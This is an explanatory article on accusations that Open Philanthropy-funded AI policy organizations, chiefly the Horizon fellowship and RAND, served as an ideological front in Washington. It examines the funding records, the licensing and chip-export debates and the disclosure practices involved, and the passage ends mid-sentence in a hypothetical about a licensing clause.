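# How AI policy organizations try to avoid looking like an ideological front

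## The funding network and what Politico reported

AI policy organizations are the think tanks, fellowship programs and advocacy groups that advise governments on artificial intelligence. Several of the best-known ones in the United States have received money from the same donor, and since 2023 critics have accused them of being a front for that donor's beliefs. By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism, the movement behind much of the money, by name.

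An ideological front is an organization that presents itself as independent while advancing the agenda of a sponsor or movement it does not name. A group that openly promotes its sponsor's agenda is an advocate, not a front. Failing to disclose a donor is a lesser fault if the group still sets its own agenda.

It takes much less to look like a front than to be one. An outsider who sees one donor funding several offices, and former colleagues hiring one another, will suspect that someone at the center is directing them. The suspicion may be right, but confirming it takes evidence about who chooses the work and who knew about the money.

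Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how time and money can do the most good. Part of the movement prioritizes the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to the movement, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a Washington nonprofit that places technical specialists in government offices and think tanks for a year or two and pays their salaries.

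### How the fellowship works

The program began under the name of its funder, Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a technology policy fellowship and told applicants that managing the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology on society was one of its top priorities. It wanted people who were considering policy careers and had an interest or expertise in those effects. Applicants submitted essays and a statement of motivation, and outside advisers helped to judge them. The funder's concerns were therefore openly part of the selection process.

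Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for the 2022 cohort to cover grants to individual fellows, grants to some of their hosts, and the cost of running the program. The award dates from January 2022, according to *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, an entry in the grant records of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. The grant came to about $191,000 for each of the fifteen fellows. Ten fellows went to think tanks and similar nonprofits, three to executive agencies, and only two to Congress, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Senate Commerce subcommittee.

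Under the original plan, fellows going to think tanks and agencies trained part-time for eight weeks, about seven hours a week, and spent a weekend together in Washington. Those going to Congress trained full-time for three weeks with a partner organization. The training covered policy writing and analysis, and how the relevant institutions work. Each fellow then had to find a host. Program staff made introductions and coached fellows for interviews, but the host decided whom to take. Fellows who did not find a host in time left the program.

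Open Philanthropy paid some fellows directly with a scholarship grant and others through a think tank or partner organization, depending largely on what the host required. Its own description of the work in Congress included preparing for hearings, building coalitions and drafting legislation, so the claim that privately paid fellows could work on bills doesn't depend on critics' accounts.

Remco Zwetsloot ran this first cycle as a project inside Open Philanthropy and then set up Horizon as a separate nonprofit. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said Open Philanthropy had provided launch grants and Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. The magazine named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, and reported that Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first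 independent year. Most fellows earned $105,000 at the time, and junior fellows earned $70,000. Zwetsloot did not want low pay to keep people out, or high pay to attract people who would refuse a government salary afterwards.

The later money is harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both sponsor donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts. Public filings list the sponsor as the giver, so the original donor may not be visible. Horizon also makes grants. Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE* shows $544,000 to the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). TechCongress and AAAS run congressional fellowships themselves.

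The steps have changed little since. For the cohort that starts work in 2027, Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test, followed by training from January to March and matching with hosts in April and May. Junior fellows, who may go only to think tanks, now receive base pay of $78,000. Fellows receive $130,000, and those in a new senior grade receive at least $190,000. The host supervises and directs the work. A Rutgers notice for the same cohort lists the White House and the personal offices of House members among past hosts.

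Horizon reports that more than 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government, but it doesn't break the figure down by office. If the figure is roughly right, most of the program's effect on government comes from alumni's later careers, when Horizon no longer pays their salaries.

### The article of 13 October 2023

On 13 October 2023, Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He linked the fellows to a network urging Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks, and he quoted critics who feared that Congress would neglect more immediate rules for technology companies.

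Much of the Politico article's force came from its list of the offices that hosted fellows. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) went through that list in Fortune. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was heading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation. His three chief lieutenants on the subject, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled plans to require companies to get a government license to develop the most advanced AI systems. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. The four senators who hosted fellows were two Democrats and two Republicans. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, on the House Science Committee and on the Senate Commerce Committee.

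Bordelon put the first fellowship grant at nearly $3 million, which matches Open Philanthropy's record. He also reported grants of $5.5 million and $10 million to the RAND Corporation, a large research organization with long ties to the Defense Department, and of $55 million and $42 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy confirms the $5.5 million grant, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. He put the money into a technology policy training program and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a further $10.5 million in October 2023, again at Matheny's discretion, which is probably the grant Bordelon reported as $10 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records another $2.5 million in May 2025, after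 the article appeared.

The same people and institutions recur in these transactions. Zwetsloot helped launch CSET, whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. He conceived the fellowship there after finding it risky to hire technical people without policy experience. Matheny also worked at CSET before he went to the White House and then to RAND. CSET took one of the first fellows, and RAND hosted later ones. These connections are compatible with a small field in which specialists change jobs often, but they looked coordinated when set out in a single article.

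Open Philanthropy had closer ties to AI companies than an ordinary grantmaker would. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted, and Zwetsloot had worked there for a few months as a contractor. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had sat on OpenAI's board, and his wife, Daniela Amodei, is the president of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested. These ties don't prove that anyone instructed a fellow to favor either company, but they give an outsider a fair reason to ask whether anyone did.

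Lazzaro called the influence covert. That description doesn't fit the first cohort well, because Open Philanthropy had put its name on the program and advertised for applicants on its own website two years earlier. It fits somewhat better once Horizon ran the program, because a fellow's title no longer named the original funder and congressional colleagues had to know or ask where Horizon's money came from.

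### The legal basis

Bordelon traced the arrangement to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which he said lets nonprofits pay for fellows on Capitol Hill as well as in federal agencies. The regulations in the eCFR, the government's online code of federal rules, support his account of the agencies. They provide for temporary assignments between the federal government and states, localities, tribal governments, universities and other eligible organizations.

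The claim about Capitol Hill is doubtful. The Act's definition of a "Federal agency", which GovInfo reproduces, covers executive agencies, military departments, the courts and several bodies that serve Congress, among them the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office and the Botanic Garden. It does not list the House, the Senate, their committees or their members' offices. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal staff is not much like the bodies listed. Congressional fellowships are also older than the Act. The American Political Science Association has placed fellows on congressional staffs since 1953. The authority for privately paid fellows in Congress most likely comes from each chamber's own ethics and staffing rules.

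The article's central facts hold despite the error, because the offices did take the fellows and an outside body did pay them. The error matters more to anyone who wants to change the practice, because amending the Act would affect fellows in the agencies but probably not those in Congress. When Senator Ted Cruz objected in 2024 to the use of the Act to recruit AI policy staff, he addressed his letters to federal agencies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

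### The later articles

Politico had already run a British version of the story. On 14 September 2023 Laurie Clarke published *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans*, about the movement's influence on the government in London. After the October article, Bordelon kept to the subject for several months:

- On 30 October 2023 he wrote about the politics of President Biden's executive order on AI.
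- On 3 December he reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay for AI fellows in Senate offices through AAAS. AAAS (2023) had told its alumni about a new "AI Rapid Response" cohort that autumn.
- In mid-December he reported that RAND had played a key part in Biden's order. A letter to RAND on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee cites his finding that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts; a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.
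- On 26 December he reported that members of Congress had warned the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal science agency, over an AI grant to RAND.
- On 30 December he described a clash of cultures between Silicon Valley's AI factions and Washington's established technology policy circles.
- In early 2024 Politico reported that two nonprofits with billionaire backing, the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety, had begun to lobby Washington directly about extinction risk. Many critics, as Schonauer (2024), in *Trending*, summarized the piece, saw a smokescreen to head off regulation and competition.

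The 3 December article is the most useful for judging the October one. It showed that private money for congressional AI staff also came from outside effective altruism, some of it directly from companies with products to sell.

### Why the story caught on

Effective altruism's public reputation had already suffered when Bordelon's article appeared. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the movement's largest donors, was on trial for fraud in New York. Readers who knew the movement only from that trial now learned that people close to it were advising senators.

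Congressional offices wanted more technical help than they could get. When Open Philanthropy planned the fellowship, it noted that 100 offices were interested in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019, and that TechCongress received seven placement offers for each fellow it selected in 2020. TechCongress' *Announcing our June 2023 Fellows' Placements* (2023) gives a total of 24 technologists for Congress that year, so Horizon was one of several suppliers. Because technical help was scarce, offices welcomed it, and a single fellow could be the person in the office who knew the most about AI. This made it matter more who paid the fellow.

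The timing also helped, because the Senate had opened a series of forums on AI only weeks before, and critics complained that senators were taking advice from the executives who stood to profit. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* cites a count by OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, of 460 organizations lobbying on AI in 2023, up more than 190% in a year.

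The story also appealed to readers who otherwise disagreed. In Fortune, Lazzaro presented it as Silicon Valley swaying officials from the inside. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, called Open Philanthropy a left-wing organization and wrote that its fellows were there to shift policy's focus toward existential risk.

### First reactions within the movement

In the first days after publication, effective altruists online disagreed about how much of the article to accept. Some thought that Politico had a record of treating the movement in bad faith and that Bordelon had held its critics to a lower standard of proof than its defenders. They objected especially to a remark by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who mocked the fear of an AI takeover as something out of *The Terminator* and asked what the evidence for it was. They replied that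 the movement had written at great length on that question and that a reporter could have found the material in minutes.

Other commenters conceded more. One found the worry about investments, board seats and a marriage entirely reasonable, and thought that people with less trust in Open Philanthropy were not arguing in bad faith. The same commenter guessed with about 70% confidence that Horizon would look no worse than other corporate and foundation partnerships in Washington, and asked for evidence either way. Another wrote that Open Philanthropy's focus on catastrophic risk and its influence in Congress were facts, and that the movement had explained itself mostly to people who already agreed with it.

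The commenters said little about changing how the fellowship worked. One suggestion was that people working on catastrophic risk should visibly cooperate with those working on the harms of existing systems. One participant worried that funders might refuse to support public campaigns for a pause in AI development for fear of losing their influence inside the companies. Only a handful of people chose to comment, so their views are weak evidence of what the movement as a whole thought.

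## The accusation of capture and the replies to it

Some effective altruists who read the Politico article asked for evidence for or against the accusation. The relevant evidence depends on which accusation is meant, because critics made three that people often confuse. The first is industry capture, meaning that public rules are bent toward the interests of the companies they govern. The second is agenda displacement, meaning that attention to one set of risks takes up the limited time a legislature has for others. The third is that a movement's beliefs steered policy. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a sincere believer with no stake in any company might persuade a senator to back a rule that hurts the whole AI industry.

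### Industry capture and the licensing dispute

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. To prove capture here, a critic would have to show both that a rule favored OpenAI or Anthropic at the public's expense and that the companies' interests led to the rule through the funder or the fellows. The charge would be weaker if the companies opposed the rule, if it cost them more than it cost their rivals, or if the government never adopted it.

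The argument in 2023 was mostly about licensing the most advanced AI systems, which Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed in a legislative framework. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that only some companies could cope with licensing, so it would entrench the leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself urged Congress to require licenses. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that the costs would fall on companies with vast resources, and that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because they build less dangerous systems and would not need a license.

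Raji and Levine seem to have different competitors in mind. Levine is right that a start-up with a modest model pays nothing, because it stays outside the licensing regime. A start-up that wants to match OpenAI's best model has to apply for a license, and the lawyers, tests and delays take a larger share of its budget than of OpenAI's. Wei and colleagues interviewed an economist who thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That is a fair answer on cost, but a regulator with the discretion to refuse a license can still keep out a rival that could easily afford one.

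The two companies also disagreed about licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, tweeted in June 2023 that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". His public objection counts against the claim that the network pushed licensing on behalf of both companies.

Dustin Moskovitz told Bordelon that he would put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Levine added that the 2017 grant to OpenAI bought no equity, and that Luke Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy officer on Anthropic's board, had no financial interest in the company. If Moskovitz keeps his pledge, a rule that favors Anthropic will not make him richer, but it could give his philanthropy more to spend. The pledge is therefore a better reply to the suspicion of personal greed than to that of a conflict of interest.

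The critics' most suggestive fact is that the Horizon fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. The senator's spokesperson would not tell Bordelon whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and said that Blumenthal makes his own decisions. Nobody has shown that the fellow wrote any of the plan. Congress never enacted the framework, so by the definition above, licensing was at most an attempt at capture.

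Wei and colleagues studied what capture of AI policy would look like in practice. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, funders and people at think tanks, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most. Interviewees named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. Most feared that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, which is the form of capture Raji described. Most did not think anyone had captured American AI policy yet.

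These results make Raji's scenario look less typical, but they can't settle the case against Open Philanthropy. The sample was small and not random, and the study covered only corporate influence. RAND, which Bordelon had described as part of the network, also conducted the study and funded it with gifts from RAND's supporters.

Companies' lobbying since then fits the interviewees' fears fairly well. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes a coalition of technology companies that tried, and apparently failed, to use the annual defense bill to stop states from regulating AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator but concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

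Sincere advocates can serve a company's interests without meaning to. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, applies the economist Bruce Yandle's model of "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. In Yandle's example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers support it for the profits. A believer in catastrophic risk and an AI company could likewise both support licensing without either paying or instructing the other. A newer proposal raises the same concern. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an attempt to free AI companies from some antitrust law. An exemption could help companies cooperate on safety but also help them collude.

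### Whether catastrophic risk crowded out other problems

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that Congress has a very short attention span on technology, and that people in the field felt they would get "one shot" before it moved on. He argued that if senators used it on hypothetical disasters, they would do nothing about bias, misinformation or privacy. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society made a similar argument in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. He said that nonprofits tied to effective altruism were spending $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much room that left for other views.

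RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. This is true of analysts, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about legislators, who have far less time for the subject. To establish that catastrophic risk displaced work on present harms, a critic would need to show that it took up much of the time Congress spent on AI and that bills on present harms would otherwise have advanced. The charge would be weaker if Congress kept returning to AI or acted on present harms anyway.

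Congress did keep returning to AI:

- In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators published a roadmap for AI policy. It drew headlines for its focus on innovation, as Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, noted, though it had a section on safeguarding against risks.
- The House Science Committee approved a batch of bills that Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* records. One would have had a federal agency catalog good practice on transparency, security and safety.
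- In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.
- In late 2025 and 2026 the fights in Congress were over chip exports, state AI laws and antitrust.

State laws address both kinds of risk. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, and California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

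The "one shot" prediction therefore looks wrong. Congress had several chances, and the one law on this list deals with a present harm. A weaker version of the charge may still be right, because nobody knows what the committees would have done with the hours they spent on catastrophic risk. But many other concerns also competed for those hours. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies telling policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Judging by what Congress argued about in 2025 and 2026, that argument influenced it more than warnings of extinction did. The attempt to block state laws was also a more direct threat to rules on bias than any fellowship, since it would have stopped states from regulating AI at all.

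### Policy steered by a movement's beliefs

The accusation of capture is that people with a particular set of beliefs got the government to do something it would not otherwise have done. Influencing policy is not necessarily wrong, since think tanks exist to do it. The accusation would be weaker if officials already wanted the policy, if other supporters were enough to explain its adoption, or if the people accused did not hold those beliefs.

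*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examined how the AI safety community's beliefs spread through four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It concluded that effective altruists and overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community's members work across companies, universities and policy organizations, which Ahmed and her colleagues argue gives it a lasting voice in debates about AI. Shazeda Ahmed, the lead author, said in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, that the team began with the grants of the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's philanthropy. She described people posting research on forums without peer review and building on one another's work quickly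 because they felt it was urgent.

The study is good evidence that the community exists and recruits deliberately, but it doesn't trace any law or regulation back to the community. Ahmed also told Hendrix that some professors took Future Fund money simply as a grant, without looking into the ideas behind it, and that some people liked the community but did not accept all its ideas. A list of grantees therefore doesn't reliably show who shares the community's beliefs.

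Horizon and Open Philanthropy told Bordelon that they did not screen fellows for beliefs about long-term AI risk. But he found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy offered to consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said there that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Mentioning the interest still makes some kinds of people more likely to apply than others, though sharing it does not commit them to a position on any bill.

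#### RAND

The best evidence of influence on policy comes from RAND. On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, an information scientist there whom Bordelon called a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The proposal was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Alstott wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, that it was not a RAND report, and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said the draft was not yet final.

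Open Philanthropy's $5.5 million grant to RAND dates from that month. Hiday said that the money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines keep funders from influencing its analysis. The timing gives him some support. Forty staffers had already seen Alstott's detailed proposal, so he had probably begun it before the grant could have paid for it. But a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who already agree with them, and a foundation can do the same.

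In September 2023, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks, and Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had underscored his fright. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing both to the House Science Committee and in The Washington Post.

RAND then helped with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Matheny told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a major executive action due the next week. Senator Ted Cruz's September 2024 letter to RAND, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had been closely involved in section 4 of the order. This section required developers of powerful models to give the government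 training records and safety test results. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations from Alstott's testimony.

Cruz opposed the order, and in making his comparison he did not check whether other advisers had recommended the same six things. He also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Even so, Matheny's own remark and the spokesperson's admission that RAND had recommended some provisions leave little doubt that RAND shaped part of the order.

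It is harder to say how much of this was due to the movement. Alstott and Matheny had both worked in the Biden White House, which might explain their access without any help from a funder. The order required reports instead of the licensing regime Alstott had proposed. It was also much broader than section 4. The summary in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), lists privacy, algorithmic discrimination and job disruption alongside safety.

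The order led to a new AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and members of Congress soon pushed back. On 14 December 2023, three Republicans and three Democrats who led the House Science Committee and its subcommittees wrote to NIST's director about the institute. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Representative Valerie Foushee's office, presents the letter as a call for care in funding research. *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023), from DailyAI, connects it to worries about groups like RAND. The committee had a Horizon fellow on its staff that October, and its leaders still questioned research funding that might have gone to the fellow's side of the debate, which would be surprising if a fellow could control a committee.

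#### Senator Banks and the GAIN AI Act

In 2025 the Washington Examiner raised a similar suspicion about a bill. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow and then introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would require chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Many effective altruists support controls on chip exports to China. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also wrote letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about Nvidia's dealings with China. The newspaper asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and the office did not respond.

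Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that hosts direct the fellows' work. A source close to Horizon said that fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments. Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

The fellow may well have worked on the bill, since helping with legislation is a normal part of the job. Showing that the fellow caused it is much harder. Hosts and fellows choose each other, so a senator who already worries about China is more likely to want a fellow who knows about chips. The bill also had plenty of other support. Banks and Warren offered it together as an amendment to the defense bill on 2 September (Congressional Record, 2025). Microsoft and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation backed it, while Nvidia and the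 chip industry's association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Microsoft buys these chips in large numbers, so it had an obvious commercial reason to want priority. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, a critique from a Washington think tank, calls the bill a form of protectionism, a motive unrelated to AI catastrophe.

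The Senate passed the defense bill with the amendment included by 77 votes to 20 (Washington Technology, *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment*, 2025). White House officials then urged Congress to reject the amendment, and lawmakers left it out of the final bill in December. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credits the outcome to Nvidia. So if the fellow did help write the measure, ordinary corporate lobbying was still enough to stop it.

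People can reach the same view on chips from very different starting points. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, says that a Trump administration rule of January 2026 took up the core principles of the GAIN AI Act, and that Banks then got a successor to the act into the Senate's next defense bill. The administration had thus adopted a policy that many effective altruists like, though by September 2026 it was attacking effective altruism.

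Drafts or emails showing that the fellow proposed the idea would be better evidence, as would an account from a colleague who was there. Someone could also check whether the host offices sponsored more bills of this kind after the fellows arrived, compared with similar offices that had no fellow.

### Other funders

Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were also helping to pay for AI fellows in the Senate. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that some government roles have no public funding, so companies can fill the gap. Another thought that companies might pay for technical staff because badly designed rules are bad for business. The former congressional staffer suspected that companies also benefit because offices with more technical expertise are sometimes less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation.

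Venkatasubramanian compared Open Philanthropy's network to the one built by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and told Bordelon that it was "the same playbook" of putting people in various places and funding them. The comparison suggests that Open Philanthropy did not invent this kind of influence, but it doesn't show that the practice is harmless.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, proposed that congressional fellows not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, and not draft laws from which their backers could gain. He described the Horizon fellows as the AI industry placing its staff in Congress. That description better fits the fellows funded by Google and Microsoft, which sell the products Congress would be regulating, than those backed by Open Philanthropy, whose financial stake was indirect. But Open Philanthropy had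 a clear policy interest, so the first half of Stretton's rule would cover both groups. Applied strictly, the rule would keep most privately funded AI fellows from working on AI, and congressional offices would lose the expertise they took the fellows on for.

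## Disclosing funders, conflicts and affiliations

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from," which congressional offices could have provided without losing any fellows. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he said that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask the program's ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or leading AI companies. He compared the arrangement to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby, using a nominally separate foundation to fund foreign policy experts for congressional offices.

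Skaggs was asking what other people know about a fellow, while Stretton was asking what the fellow may work on. An office could satisfy either of them without satisfying the other.

### Horizon's answers

Remco Zwetsloot told Brendan Bordelon that Horizon's fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals or direct fellows to particular offices, and that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when Bordelon asked what portion of Horizon's funding still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first grant, because the number was still "in flux". He said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even while Horizon's founders were running the program as Open Philanthropy consultants.

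The recruitment material makes the independence claim harder to accept for the early cohorts. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*, a notice on the effective altruism movement's online forum, said the aim was to grow the community of people working where US policy meets the funder's "longtermism-motivated work". (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.) *Apply to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* (2022), the call for the second cohort, listed "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's priorities in AI, biosecurity, and other global risks" first among the selection criteria besides seniority.

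That goes further than the August 2022 document Bordelon found, which only offered to consider people who shared the funder's interests. Horizon's tax return for 2022 reports that it screened applications that year, so it probably applied this criterion to some of the fellows who were in Washington in October 2023. Zwetsloot's statement that Horizon did not screen for belief in long-term AI risk could still be accurate, since a person can want to work on AI or biosecurity without expecting a catastrophe. But his answer gave readers no indication that the funder's priorities were a selection criterion.

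By the time Bordelon looked, Horizon's fellowship page no longer contained the language of the August 2022 document. Horizon may have had no reason to keep another organization's priorities in its own rules, or it may have wanted to look less connected to that organization. A dated note explaining the change would have let outsiders tell which.

The plan for the second cohort of Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship* required the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy to agree to any extension, which gave the funder a say in who stayed for another term.

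Horizon has since stated its rules more fully. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2023 that Horizon had a written fundraising policy and would turn down donors who wanted to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. In 2025 Horizon told the Washington Examiner that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum.

The fundraising policy should stop a donor from asking for a particular clause. It does little about a donor who thinks Washington neglects catastrophic risk and expects technically trained people to agree, because that donor doesn't need to ask for anything specific.

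### What the tax filings leave unseen

The public copy of Horizon's 2022 return withholds its donors' names, as US law allows, but readers can identify them from the amounts. Horizon took in $11,937,990 that year, which is exactly the sum of two grants listed by Grantable, one of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, which Grantable dates to 2023, and one of $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

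Another line in the return supports the match. The tax rules generally count each donor's gifts only up to 2% of the total when determining whether a charity has broad public support. For Horizon, 2% of income was $238,760. The return lists $100,000 more than that, $338,760, as public support, which is what one very large donor and one gift of $100,000 would produce. So all of Horizon's income in its first year almost certainly came from organizations that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund. Zwetsloot could have told Bordelon this about 2022, whatever the share was by October 2023.

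Horizon's funding is harder to trace in the later years. Its revenue was $4.4 million in 2023 and $13.1 million in 2024. Grantable's 2024 entries include about $11.2 million from sponsors of donor-advised funds. If the dates are right, roughly 86% of that year's revenue came from accounts whose owners the public can't identify. The money could have come from one person or several hundred, and they could include Moskovitz or people who dislike his views. Grantable's compilation isn't fully reliable, since it lists $30.1 million in grants over three years in which Horizon reported $29.4 million in revenue.

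Donors use these accounts for ordinary reasons, such as taking a tax deduction before they have chosen a charity. Some donors may have found Horizon through Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. In its recommendation, Founders Pledge praises Horizon's placement record but does not mention Open Philanthropy, so even a donor might not know that Open Philanthropy paid for Horizon's launch.

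Horizon's board members sign a conflict-of-interest policy every year. The policy also covers the selection of applicants. In 2022 Horizon gave outsiders a copy only if they asked. Its three voting directors that year were Zwetsloot, managing director Joan Gass, and Helen Toner, who was also on OpenAI's board until November 2023. According to the Examiner, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In September 2023 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. RAND told Bordelon that it had reviewed his seat on the trust for conflicts and that he had no financial interest in it.

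Brookings, one of Washington's oldest think tanks and a host of Horizon fellows, has published a list of its donors since 1983. When a donor funds a particular report or event, Brookings names the donor there. It does not let companies, corporate foundations or governments give anonymously. Individuals and other foundations may ask for anonymity, which Brookings discourages but considers case by case. Some of Horizon's donors could therefore remain unnamed even under Brookings's rules. Horizon could still publish the share of its money that comes from its largest funder without identifying any new donor.

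### A fellow and a licensing clause

Suppose a foundation pays a fellow's salary through a nonprofit, and the foundation's donor owns shares in an AI company, Company A. A senator wants a bill that requires a license for expensive training runs and asks the fellow to draft the clause that sets the cutoff.

Suppose a license costs any applicant $5 million in lawyers and tests. That would add 0.5% to the cost of Company A's $1 billion training run and 10% to the cost of a smaller rival's $50 million run. A cutoff of $100 million would require only Company A to get a license, while a cutoff of $25 million would require both companies to get one. The donor's shares would probably do better under the lower cutoff. But a fellow who sincerely feared a catastrophe might prefer the lower cutoff too, because it covers more systems, so a reader couldn't tell from the clause alone why the fellow chose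 it.

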